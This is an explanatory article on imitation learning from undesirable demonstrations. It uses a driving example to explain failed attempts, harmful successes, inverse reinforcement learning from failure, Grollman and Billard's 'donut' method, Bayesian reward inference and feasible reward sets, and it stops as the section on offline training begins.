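# Learning from undesirable demonstrations: imitation learning beyond expert-only data

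## What is an undesirable demonstration, and why learn from one?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, often a robot or a car, learns to act from recordings of behaviour, usually by people. It spares engineers from programming every rule by hand and from much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s, among the earliest successes. ALVINN used a neural network with only five hidden units to turn a coarse camera image into a steering decision, well enough to drive across North America.

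An undesirable demonstration is a recording of behaviour that someone has marked as behaviour the learner should not reproduce. Most researchers in imitation learning assume that the recorded behaviour is worth copying. An undesirable demonstration might show a driver who misjudges a bend and ends up on the kerb, or one who reaches the airport early by running red lights. Some authors use "non-preferred", "undesired" or "negative" to mean much the same thing. Such recordings are often easy to obtain, and they provide direct evidence of where the limits are, which recordings of good driving lack.

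### Basic concepts

When a car approaches a traffic light, the *situation* (often called the *state*, $s$) is whatever matters at that moment: the car's position and speed, the colour of the light, and the other traffic. The *action* $a$ is what the driver does next, such as braking or accelerating. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.1 when the light turns amber twenty metres ahead. A recording of the whole drive, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, is a *trajectory* or *demonstration*. The standard model, a Markov decision process, makes the simplifying assumption that the next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

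A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores one step, say 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving three steps from now is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. The *return* of a policy is the average discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action, with later steps discounted. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, define it as

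$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Suppose the car meets the amber light and brakes at step 2 in half of its drives, and at no other step. The occupancy of that pair is then $0.1 \times 0.81 \times 0.5$, or about 0.04. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies of all pairs add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. The return is the sum of $d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under any reward, which is why so many methods are designed to match occupancies.

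Matching two distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. Suppose an expert at the amber light brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while a learner does each half the time. With the learner as $p$ and the expert as $q$, the divergence is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}$, about 0.51. With the roles swapped, it is about 0.37. The order matters a great deal in extreme cases. If the expert never accelerated at amber, the divergence would be about 0.69 with the expert first but infinite with the learner first, because the learner sometimes accelerates.

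### Copying the action or inferring the aim

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes training a probabilistic policy as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, $-\sum\log\pi(a\mid s)$. If 70 of 100 recorded drivers braked at the amber light and 30 accelerated, the best-fitting policy brakes with probability 0.7, whether or not the 30 were good drivers. Cloning has trouble even with good drivers, because recordings cannot cover every situation and a small error can take the car into one the experts never encountered. Maximising likelihood is also equivalent to minimising the KL divergence with the expert's distribution as the first argument, which, as Osa and colleagues explain, tends to average over distinct ways of doing a task. If half the experts pass a stalled van on the left and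 half on the right, a policy that can represent only one central steering angle will steer at the van.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, then looks for a policy that does well by that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe it as a way to learn why the expert acts in a certain way, whereas cloning is a way to learn how. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as an example because it is hard to write down how its aims trade off. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the junction might be arrival, red lights crossed and kerb strikes. The learner must find the weights. A reward learned this way can carry over to junctions that were not recorded. However, many sets of weights fit the same behaviour,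 including all zeros, under which all drives are equally good.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) handles this ambiguity by choosing the most random distribution over drives whose average feature totals match the recordings. This adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the match itself. On a road network where each action has only one possible outcome, the distribution has the form $P(\tau)\propto e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}$, where $f(\tau)$ lists the feature totals of drive $\tau$ and $w$ the reward weights. Drives with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting raises a feature's weight when its average total is higher in the recordings than in the model's drives, and lowers it when the total is lower, until the two match. On GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the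 model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance of the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, handles actions with uncertain outcomes. It was the most popular formulation by the time of Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, write the search as a contest over the reward $r$ and the policy $\pi$:

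$$\max_r\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{d^E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

Here $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, $H$ is the policy's entropy (its randomness) and $\psi$ is a penalty that regularizes the reward. The goal is to find the reward under which the expert outperforms the best other policy by the largest margin.

### The expert-only assumption

All three methods rely on the demonstrator being good at the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define imitation learning as using data from "proficient agents", and Osa and colleagues say that researchers often assume optimal, or at least good, demonstrations. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reviews recent two-armed robot systems and the large shared datasets, and finds the same assumption behind all of them. Maximum-entropy methods can tolerate an occasional bad drive as noise, but they match the average of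 the recordings, so a large number of bad drives changes what they learn to imitate.

In practice, the assumption of expert-only data fails because experts cost money and are scarce in some fields. It is cheaper to record what people already do, but Hoang and colleagues point out in *UNIQ* that a carmaker collecting its customers' driving data will also collect their traffic violations.

Failures accumulate wherever people test robots. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released every episode from a benchmark of seven policies on twelve tabletop tasks. The release contains 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by the policies, of which 2,288 (73%) failed. All 270 attempts at clipping in a cable failed. None of eight comparable benchmarks had released its attempts as a labelled collection. However, the operator stopped recording successful attempts at the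 moment of completion and let failures run on, so a model could learn to spot a failure from its length alone.

People can also fail on purpose. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* that a non-expert with a safe simulator can often demonstrate several ways of failing, even when expert demonstrations are scarce. They add that learner drivers routinely produce failures, and that labelling a drive as failed is easy, whereas writing a reward function for driving would be infeasible.

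Failures are harder to collect in driving than in tasks like picking up a cup, because nobody wants to cause crashes to get data. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses written crash reports from the US road-safety agency, because the usual public driving logs contain only safe driving. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects undesirable paths from a stock of 16,000 ready-made ones. For each recorded scene, it keeps the paths that run on average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the expert's and that an automatic safety evaluator scores at zero. At least one path qualified for 85.8% of the training samples, at a median distance of 0.80 metres. A learner that sees only the expert's path has little evidence that a path less than a metre away can be one to avoid.

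### Kinds of non-expert data

Non-expert recordings differ in what they show, and also in how much anyone knows about them.

| Kind of data | What comes with the recording | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Failed demonstration | A label: the driver tried and did not succeed | The car brakes late, mounts the kerb and stays there |
| Harmful success | A label: the driver succeeded by unacceptable means | The car crosses on red and arrives early |
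| Mediocre attempt | A label, or just a suspicion, that the driver is no expert | The car dithers at a green light and arrives late |
| Unlabelled demonstrations | Nothing | A month of dashcam files from a taxi firm |
| Ranked demonstrations | An order, in pairs or in levels | Drive B was better than drive A |
| Scored demonstrations | A number or rating for each | An instructor gives drive B seven out of ten |

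The rows overlap, since the taxi firm's files will include failures and harmful successes that nobody has labelled. Jang and colleagues model such a mixed set as a blend, in unknown proportion, of a policy that keeps to the constraints and one that breaks them. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real drives rarely fall into two distinct groups. That seems right for driving, where many people go slightly over the speed limit and very few go at double it.

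Labels for whole recordings are also coarse. *LOPAL* (2026), a paper on imperfect robot demonstrations, criticizes global ratings for obscuring changes in quality within a single demonstration. A rating of seven out of ten could describe a drive that was passable throughout or one with nine good minutes and one very bad minute.

### Failed attempts and harmful successes

An undesirable demonstration can be a failed attempt or a harmful success, and a learner should draw different lessons from each. For example, we can describe a drive with three numbers: whether the car arrived (1 if it did, 0 if not), how many red lights it crossed, and how many times it struck the kerb. A good drive is (1, 0, 0), the failed drive in the table is (0, 0, 1), and the harmful success is (1, 1, 0).

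Suppose someone runs inverse reinforcement learning on these drives, mistaking them for expert demonstrations. From the failed drive, it would wrongly infer that the driver wanted to hit kerbs. From the harmful success, it would correctly infer that the driver wanted to arrive and didn't mind running red lights. The failed driver had an acceptable aim and carried it out badly, while the harmful driver competently pursued an aim that left out stopping at red lights. Comparing the failed drive with the good one gives information about arriving and hitting kerbs. The harmful success differs from the good drive only in running the red light, and everything else in it might be worth copying.

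Labeling both drives "bad" hides the difference between a harmful success and a failure. A policy pushed away from every feature of the harmful success is also pushed away from arriving. Burnwal and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring return and constraint violations separately. They define a non-preferred trajectory as one that has a high return but violates constraints by a large margin, for example by running red lights. They seek the policy with the highest return among those whose expected *cost*, a running total of violations, stays under a limit. This separation would help little with the failed drive, which has no high return to preserve. As Shiarlis and colleagues point out, a failure doesn't show what was wrong with it. The entire drive may have been a mistake, or it may have been nearly right except in one feature.

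### Filtering, weighting and avoiding

A designer who knows or suspects that some recordings are bad can remove them, give them less weight, or train the policy to avoid what they show. In the amber light example, 70 drivers braked and 30 accelerated. If the 30 are labeled bad and the designer removes them, a cloned policy always brakes. If the designer instead gives each of them a weight of 0.2, they count as 6 drivers out of 76, so the policy still accelerates about 8% of the time.

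The oldest way to handle undesirable demonstrations is to remove them. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy before fitting a model. Removal can work well. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites the RoboMimic study, in which dropping the lowest-quality demonstrations from a set by many operators significantly improved the policy. Without reliable labels, it is hard to know which demonstrations to drop. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* reports that automatic scores based only on the actions miss harmful structural defects.

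Weighting keeps all the data and adjusts how much each part counts. *SynIL* (2026), a method for demonstrations of mixed quality, is based on the argument that scoring each step is better than discarding samples. The weight may come from a classifier trained to recognise expert behaviour, or from a density ratio, which is the frequency of a situation-action pair in the expert data divided by its frequency in the mixed data. If braking at amber makes up 2% of the expert steps and 1% of the mixed ones, its ratio is 2.

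Removing bad examples and down-weighting them both fall short in situations that only bad drivers reach. Suppose ten recordings have the car already over the stop line on red, all ten are labeled bad, and the driver accelerates in all ten. Removal leaves no data for that situation, so the policy's action there depends on how it extrapolates from other situations. A flat weight of 0.2 is worse, because it multiplies every example in that situation and so cancels out, and the best-fitting policy accelerates every time. (A density ratio of zero would be equivalent to removal.) Only a method that trains against the bad examples, lowering the probability of the actions they show, uses the information that they are bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between imitating everything with different weights and explicitly avoiding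 part of it.

Some evidence suggests that bad examples carry information of their own. Patrikar and colleagues had people label 1,275 pairs of a driving scene and a proposed action as unsafe, safe, or reasonable, meaning safe and also what a sensible driver would choose. They then had GPT-4o, a vision-language model since superseded, do the same with similar past cases for reference. When the cases came only from ordinary driving logs, the model correctly labelled 27% of the reasonable actions and labelled 41% of them unsafe. Adding crash reports raised the share it labelled correctly to 53%, but lowered the share of unsafe actions it recognised from 68% to 50%. Patrikar and colleagues attribute many of these misses to their small collection of crashes, since the model could treat the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety. The experiment tested judgement of proposed actions and did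 not train a driving policy, so it supports the general idea of learning from bad examples more than any particular method.

Avoiding bad behaviour also leaves open what the car should do instead. Patrikar and colleagues remark that the safest policy is never to move, but that is not competent driving. Designers therefore nearly always combine the bad examples with data that steers the policy towards useful behaviour, such as a few expert demonstrations or a large unlabelled set in which most drivers reached their destinations.

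## What does a failure reveal about the task?

A failure usually reveals much less than a success. Suppose a robot faces ten identical buttons, exactly one of which opens a door. A recording of someone pressing the right button identifies it, while a recording of someone pressing a wrong one leaves nine candidates. The success provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits and the failure $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits, so the success provides about 22 times as much information. The gap is far wider if the door needs a code of five presses, because a success gives the whole code and a failure eliminates only one of 100,000 possibilities.

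Most real failures provide more information than this, because people rarely act at random. A driver who mounts the kerb on a bend has probably handled most of the bend correctly, so the recorded path is a good starting point for finding a better one. To learn more from a failure, researchers add an assumption, such as that the person came close to succeeding, that a few known features decide the outcome, or that a judge can say how far short the attempt fell.

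### The ambiguity of a failed attempt

A learner can sensibly imitate a success, even an imperfect one. There is no equally simple rule for a failure because, as Shiarlis and colleagues stress, the recording does not show which part of it was wrong. If a drive of 200 steps ends on the kerb, the mistake may have been the last turn of the wheel, the speed five seconds earlier, or the choice of lane before that. The label "failed" applies to all 200 steps, including the one where the driver correctly stopped at a red light.

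Where the mistake in a failed demonstration is most likely to be depends on the task. Xie, Li and Zhang observe in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that failed robot grasps closely resemble successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers land slightly off a stable grip. *TW-CRL* (2025) instead assumes that every failed trajectory gradually approaches a "trap state". This assumption fits a driver who took the wrong motorway exit an hour ago better than one who clipped a kerb. Other methods try to find the faulty steps within the recording.

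A robot can also learn from a failure without deciding which actions in it were wrong. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses failures only to estimate the value of situations and actions, and trains the policy on successes alone. The robot can then learn that a place is dangerous without copying or rejecting everything the demonstrator did on the way there.

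### Searching around a failed attempt

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, considered a robot that has only failures to learn from. They assumed that a failed attempt shows roughly what the person was trying to do, so the robot should try something close to that attempt without repeating it exactly.

*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) gives the full method. Its controller chooses a velocity for the robot's arm based on the arm's current position. The method fits a mixture of bell curves to the positions and velocities in the human attempts. If the attempts were successes, the robot could use the average velocity at each position, but the average of several failures is a good choice only if they happen to lie evenly around a success.

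They therefore replace each bell curve with a "donut", a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre. In one dimension, at its most extreme, the donut is

$$D(x)=2\,N(x;\mu,\sigma^2)-N\!\left(x;\mu,\tfrac{\sigma^2}{4}\right),$$

where $N$ is the normal distribution, $\mu$ is the average demonstrated velocity and $\sigma$ sets the width of the wider curve. At $x=\mu$ the two terms are equal, so the probability density of repeating the demonstrated velocity is zero. The density peaks about $0.96\sigma$ to either side. Grollman and Billard choose $\sigma$ so that the peaks lie three standard deviations from the human average. If failed launches averaged 2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, the robot would try about 1.4 or 2.6.

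The depth of the hole depends on an exploration setting, $\varepsilon = 1-\frac{1}{1+V}$, where $V$ measures the spread of the human attempts at that point. When the attempts agree, $\varepsilon$ is near 0 and the robot copies them, but the hole deepens as they spread out and $\varepsilon$ approaches 1. This assumes that people repeat the parts they are sure of and vary the parts they are unsure of. It works badly for someone who makes the same mistake every time, because the spread is small and the robot copies the mistake.

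Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks, starting each time from two failed human attempts. In one, a robot arm had to knock a foam block from below so that it landed on end. In the other, the arm had to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. Without a score to guide it, the robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 trials on the block (over ten sets of demonstrations) and 6.7 on the catapult (over three sets). They then added a score for each trial and compared the method with PoWER, an established technique for improving robot movements by reward. The table gives the number of attempts before the first success, with the spread.

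| Task | Donut | PoWER | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 5.2 ± 3.11 |
| Catapult | 7.67 ± 0.58 | 11.00 ± 5.29 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

Donut was far more consistent than PoWER, though its average lead on the block was small. Donut was no faster with a score than without one.

Both tasks involve movement in only one dimension, and the approach did much worse in more dimensions. Grollman and Billard asked six people to choose up to four settings in a simulated golf game and in a more abstract search task. They then modelled all of a person's attempts with a single bell curve and cut a hole in it at each failure. The best method overall was a baseline that had no holes and searched around the person's last attempt. In one of the harder versions, where only one point counted as a success, it needed the fewest trials for four of the six people. For one of those four,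 it took 51 trials, compared with 135 with holes of fixed size.

The button example helps to explain this result. Ruling out a small region around one failed attempt leaves almost all of a large space still to search. The useful information was where people were aiming, and that they were getting closer. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot needed more feedback, and suggested that a person might grade its trials as better, worse or unchanged. This is close to learning from rankings.

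A later experiment tested whether failed human attempts are a better starting point than random ones. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, had 13 people control a small humanoid that launched a ping-pong ball with one arm and tried to hit it with the other. Only 53 of the 266 attempts succeeded. Starting from five human attempts was no better than starting from five random ones when the robot had one setting to learn, but it was clearly better when there were two. The robot's motors also drifted, so a successful setting stopped working after about four repeats. The donut method kept adjusting, but still scored between five and eight hits in ten. However, it judged its practice trials by their distance from the average successful human attempt, so it was not learning from failure alone.

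Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, tested how well a robot can learn from only negative demonstrations. They represent a task as a map of where the robot should spend its time. Positive demonstrations add to the map and negative ones subtract from it. When all the demonstrations are negative, they are subtracted from a uniform map, so the robot is directed anywhere else. Three failed attempts at swinging up a pole on a cart were enough for a controller to get the pole upright, though only after about 20 seconds. The failures were probably enough because they leave the pole hanging most of the time, and the main alternative to hanging is standing.

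Knowing only what to avoid was not enough for a simulated robot arm to clean a table around an object. With two negative demonstrations, the arm had few collisions but left much of the table uncleaned. With five positive demonstrations, it had some collisions. With three positive and two negative demonstrations, it had no collisions and a median success score of 100%. The last two sets were the same size, so replacing two successes with two failures helped here.

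### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

Shiarlis and colleagues combine successes and failures to learn a reward. Like Ziebart and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and begin with the most random policy whose feature averages match the successes:

$$\max_\pi H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu^\pi_D=\mu^D.$$

Here $\mu^D$ lists the average feature totals in the successful demonstrations, and $\mu^\pi_D$ lists the policy's averages when it starts from the same situations. The policy should now also differ from the failures, whose averages are $\mu^F$. The obvious approach is to require a minimum difference in each feature, but that makes the constraints nonlinear and the problem much harder to solve. Shiarlis and colleagues instead give the difference a name, $z=\mu^\pi_F-\mu^F$, and reward it in the objective:

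$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi)+\theta\cdot z-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $\theta$ sets how much each difference counts, and the last term stops $\theta$ from growing without limit. A larger constant $\lambda$ gives the failures less influence.

The next step is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. This gives a weight vector $w^D$ for matching the successes and another, $w^F$, for the definition of $z$:

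$$L = H(\pi)+\theta\cdot z-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+w^D\!\cdot(\mu^\pi_D-\mu^D)+w^F\!\cdot(\mu^\pi_F-\mu^F-z).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives $z=\lambda\theta$. Doing the same for $z$ gives $\theta=w^F$. Together they yield a closed form:

$$w^F=\frac{\mu^\pi_F-\mu^F}{\lambda}.$$

Both multipliers act on the policy's feature totals, so the policy behaves as if its reward were $(w^D+w^F)\cdot\phi(s,a)$. In each round, the algorithm finds the policy for the current reward and measures its feature averages, then moves $w^D$ a small step towards matching the successes and recomputes $w^F$ from the formula.

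For example, suppose the two features are the number of junctions a car clears and the number of times it drifts out of its lane. Successful drives average (4, 1) and failed drives (4, 5). All the drives start from the same place, $\lambda$ is 10, and the current policy averages (3, 2). Then

$$w^F=\frac{(3,2)-(4,5)}{10}=(-0.1,\,-0.3).$$

The negative weight on drifting is helpful, but the negative weight on clearing junctions is a mistake, caused by the failed drivers also clearing junctions. The policy clears fewer junctions than the successful drivers, so with a step size of 0.1, $w^D$ rises by 0.1 for that feature, which cancels the penalty in the first round. But $w^D$ accumulates from round to round and $w^F$ does not. If the policy still cleared three junctions in the next round, the total weight on junctions would be $0.2-0.1=0.1$, and the policy would start to clear more of them.

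Once the policy's averages reach (4, 1), the formula gives $w^F=(0,\,-0.4)$. The penalty on junctions has disappeared because the policy now matches the failures on that feature exactly, as it should. The penalty on drifting has grown. The method thus deals with the ambiguity of failure by removing the penalty on features that successes and failures share and keeping it on features where they differ.

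However, the formula does not indicate which direction is better. If a policy drifted six times on average, more than the failed drivers, the second entry of $w^F$ would be $(6-5)/10=+0.1$, a reward for drifting. This happens because, once $\theta$ is eliminated from the objective, the added term is $\lVert z\rVert^2/2\lambda$, which increases with distance from the failures in either direction. The method therefore depends on the successes to bring the policy to the correct side of the failures first.

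This is one reason to introduce the failures gradually. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$, which keeps $w^F$ close to zero, and multiply $\lambda$ by a constant below one in each round until it reaches a minimum. Their own reason is stability, since a small step in $w^D$ can cause a large jump in $w^F$ and make both oscillate.

### Navigation and factory experiments

Shiarlis and colleagues compared their method with ordinary maximum causal entropy learning, which uses only the successes. In the first test, a simulated robot had to reach a target on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward for good behaviour and another for bad behaviour, and generated demonstrations from a near-optimal policy for each. Both kinds of demonstration had five starting situations, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times.

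The experiments varied how the two rewards were related. When the bad policy sought only collisions, the new method learned good behaviour faster and better than the baseline. It also did better when the two policies shared features, with the bad policy seeking the target as well as collisions. In a third version, the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions. The new method also avoided the obstacle better than the successful demonstrator did in this version, which is the clearest case in the experiments of failures adding something absent from the successes.

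In the collision-only version, the method with failures stayed ahead of the baseline even when Shiarlis and colleagues increased the number of starting situations for successes from 5 to 50, 200 and 2,000 and kept the failures at five. This may be because the baseline learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, whereas the method with failures learned one that was low there.

The second test was Factory, a standard planning problem in which a machine shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. It has 512 situations, ten actions and five rewarded features. The successful agent received its largest reward, 0.4, for joining the parts. The failing agent received −2 for joining them and +1 for cleaning the first part, so the two agents agreed on cleaning but not on joining. Over 15 runs, the new method came very close to the successful agent's performance and beat the baseline.

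For the third test, an expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person while avoiding someone else in a 5-by-5-metre area, producing 47 trajectories. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, in which the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The model had 837,808 situations and 1,401 features. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues first learned one reward from the successes and another from the failures, treated both as the true rewards, and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, their method substantially outperformed the baseline on the success reward and was about equal to it at avoiding bad behaviour. The researchers did not run a learned policy on the robot.

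In all three tests, the "failures" came from an agent or a person competently pursuing a bad aim, not from someone trying to do the task and falling short. The experiments therefore support learning from deliberate counterexamples more than learning from honest mistakes, which tend to be closer to success and harder to distinguish from it. The method also needs a designer to supply the right features and a label marking each demonstration as a success or a failure. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) identifies both requirements as limitations.

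### A Bayesian version

Xie and colleagues tested honest mistakes and let a neural network learn the features. They used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to every possible reward function instead of choosing one.

Each step of an expert demonstration limits the possible weights. Suppose that braking at the amber light leads on average to one arrival and no red lights crossed, and accelerating leads to one arrival and one red light crossed. If an expert brakes, the weights must satisfy $w\cdot[(1,0)-(1,1)]\ge 0$, so the weight on crossing red lights cannot be positive. The weights that satisfy this inequality make up half of the space of weights, called a *half-space*. After many steps, the possible weights are those that lie in every step's half-space.

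Reversing the inequality for every step of a failure would be a mistake, since most of the steps may have been fine. Xie and colleagues compare directions instead. For each set of demonstrations, they work out the half-spaces that the demonstrated actions imply, and those that the current policy's actions would imply in the same situations. They measure how well the two agree on a scale from 0 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The probability of a reward then has the form

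$$P(r\mid\text{data})\propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum Q(s,a)+\beta\,[\,\mathrm{sim}_{\text{success}}-\mathrm{sim}_{\text{failure}}\,]\Big)\,P(r),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected after a demonstrated action and $P(r)$ is the probability of the reward before seeing the data. Steps that successes and failures share raise both similarities and largely cancel out. With $\beta=100$, the value in the experiments, a gain of 0.01 in the bracket makes a reward about 2.7 times as likely, other things being equal. In the formula as Xie and colleagues write it, the first sum includes the failed demonstrations too, so a failure still counts partly as evidence of what the person wanted.

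People wearing virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot's gripper, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp held. Of 120 attempts with a box-shaped object, 33 failed, and of 120 with a mug, 44 failed. The researchers then measured the mean squared error between the rewards that learned grasps and successful human grasps earned at each moment. With two successes for every failure, their better variant had errors of 0.72% for the box and 2.44% for the mug. Ordinary Bayesian learning from the successes alone had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%. An earlier method that also accepts non-expert data came closer, with errors of 1.15% and 5.19%.

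They also varied the mixture while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Both error measures were about the same with four successes per failure as with two, but rose to 0.90% and 3.95% when half the demonstrations were failures. On this task, failures could therefore replace some of the successes with little increase in error. Xie and colleagues built the "true" reward in these comparisons from the positions in successful demonstrations, and neither measure was the share of grasps that held.

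### Which rewards remain possible

Even demonstrations from a perfect expert leave the reward ambiguous, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed". One way to measure the ambiguity is to describe the *feasible reward set*, all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different kinds of data may remove different parts of the ambiguity, which raises the question of which parts failures can remove.

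Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied demonstrations from an optimal expert and weaker ones, with a known upper limit on how far each weaker expert falls short. Suppose the best driver takes the main road and a weaker driver takes a side street, and each road has a reward between 0 and 1. The best driver's choice shows only that the main road is at least as good as the side street, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the weaker driver is known to fall short by at most 0.1, the side street can be at most 0.1 worse, and 9.5% of the pairs remain.

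A failure label sets a minimum shortfall, whereas a near miss sets a maximum. If "failed" means that the side street is at least 0.1 worse, 40.5% of the pairs remain. A near miss, with a shortfall of at most 0.1, therefore narrows the set much more. Raising the minimum shortfall for a failure to 0.5 would leave 12.5%. This is a version of the button example with rewards in place of buttons.

Weaker experts help only where they act differently from the best one and are still close to optimal. They also require more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning with them is never statistically easier than learning from the optimal expert alone, and that it can be much harder when the weaker experts act randomly. Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts there are. For example, a reward function can give a driver part of the arrival bonus early and subtract it later, adjusted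 for discounting, without changing which policy is best.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the optimal expert. For each demonstrator $k$, with occupancy measure $d_k$, they assume a known limit $\epsilon_k$ on the shortfall, and keep the rewards that satisfy

$$\max_{d}\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k .$$

In words, no policy can earn more than $\epsilon_k$ above what demonstrator $k$ earns. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough $\epsilon_k$ and spends enough time on situation-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. For example, if the new demonstrator spends 20% of its discounted time on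 new pairs and the others have covered 50 pairs, an $\epsilon_k$ below $0.2/50=0.004$ is sufficient, with rewards scaled to add up to one over all pairs.

They also prove two results about recovering rewards that make the unseen optimal policy optimal. The first, unsurprisingly, is that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but for each seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must rule it out. Several people who are each bad at most of a task can therefore reveal the whole task if they are bad at different parts.

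Kim and colleagues illustrated this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the average of the demonstrators and most of them handle any given portal badly. In a second test, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic with five tools, where each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly optimal one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

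These results depend on an upper limit for how badly each demonstrator might be doing, rather than on failure labels, which are easier to supply. If the limit is set too low, it can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

Failure labels have the advantage that they can exclude a reward that gives every action the same number. Every demonstrator is optimal under such a reward, so no upper limit on a shortfall can exclude it, but one success and one failure known to be worse can. Kim and colleagues need a similar comparison in practice. They choose the reward from the feasible set that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, so the baseline serves as a failed demonstration.

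Narrowing the set of possible rewards does not always bring the learned reward closer to the true one. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward behind that training from pairs of outputs. By "failures" they mean pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, not failed demonstrations. They required the reward to separate those pairs more clearly, and proved that this shrinks the set of possible rewards. When they used toxicity labels to find the failures, the distance between the learned and true rewards fell from 0.709 to 0.628 for their maximum-entropy version. When they used the fitted reward to find its own failures, the constraints still ruled out many rewards and the reward became better at telling toxic text from non-toxic text, but the distance rose to 0.822.

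## How can a policy be trained offline to avoid bad behaviour?

In offline learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions of its own. This suits driving and medicine, where a half-trained policy could hurt someone. But the recordings don't show what would have happened if a driver had acted differently.

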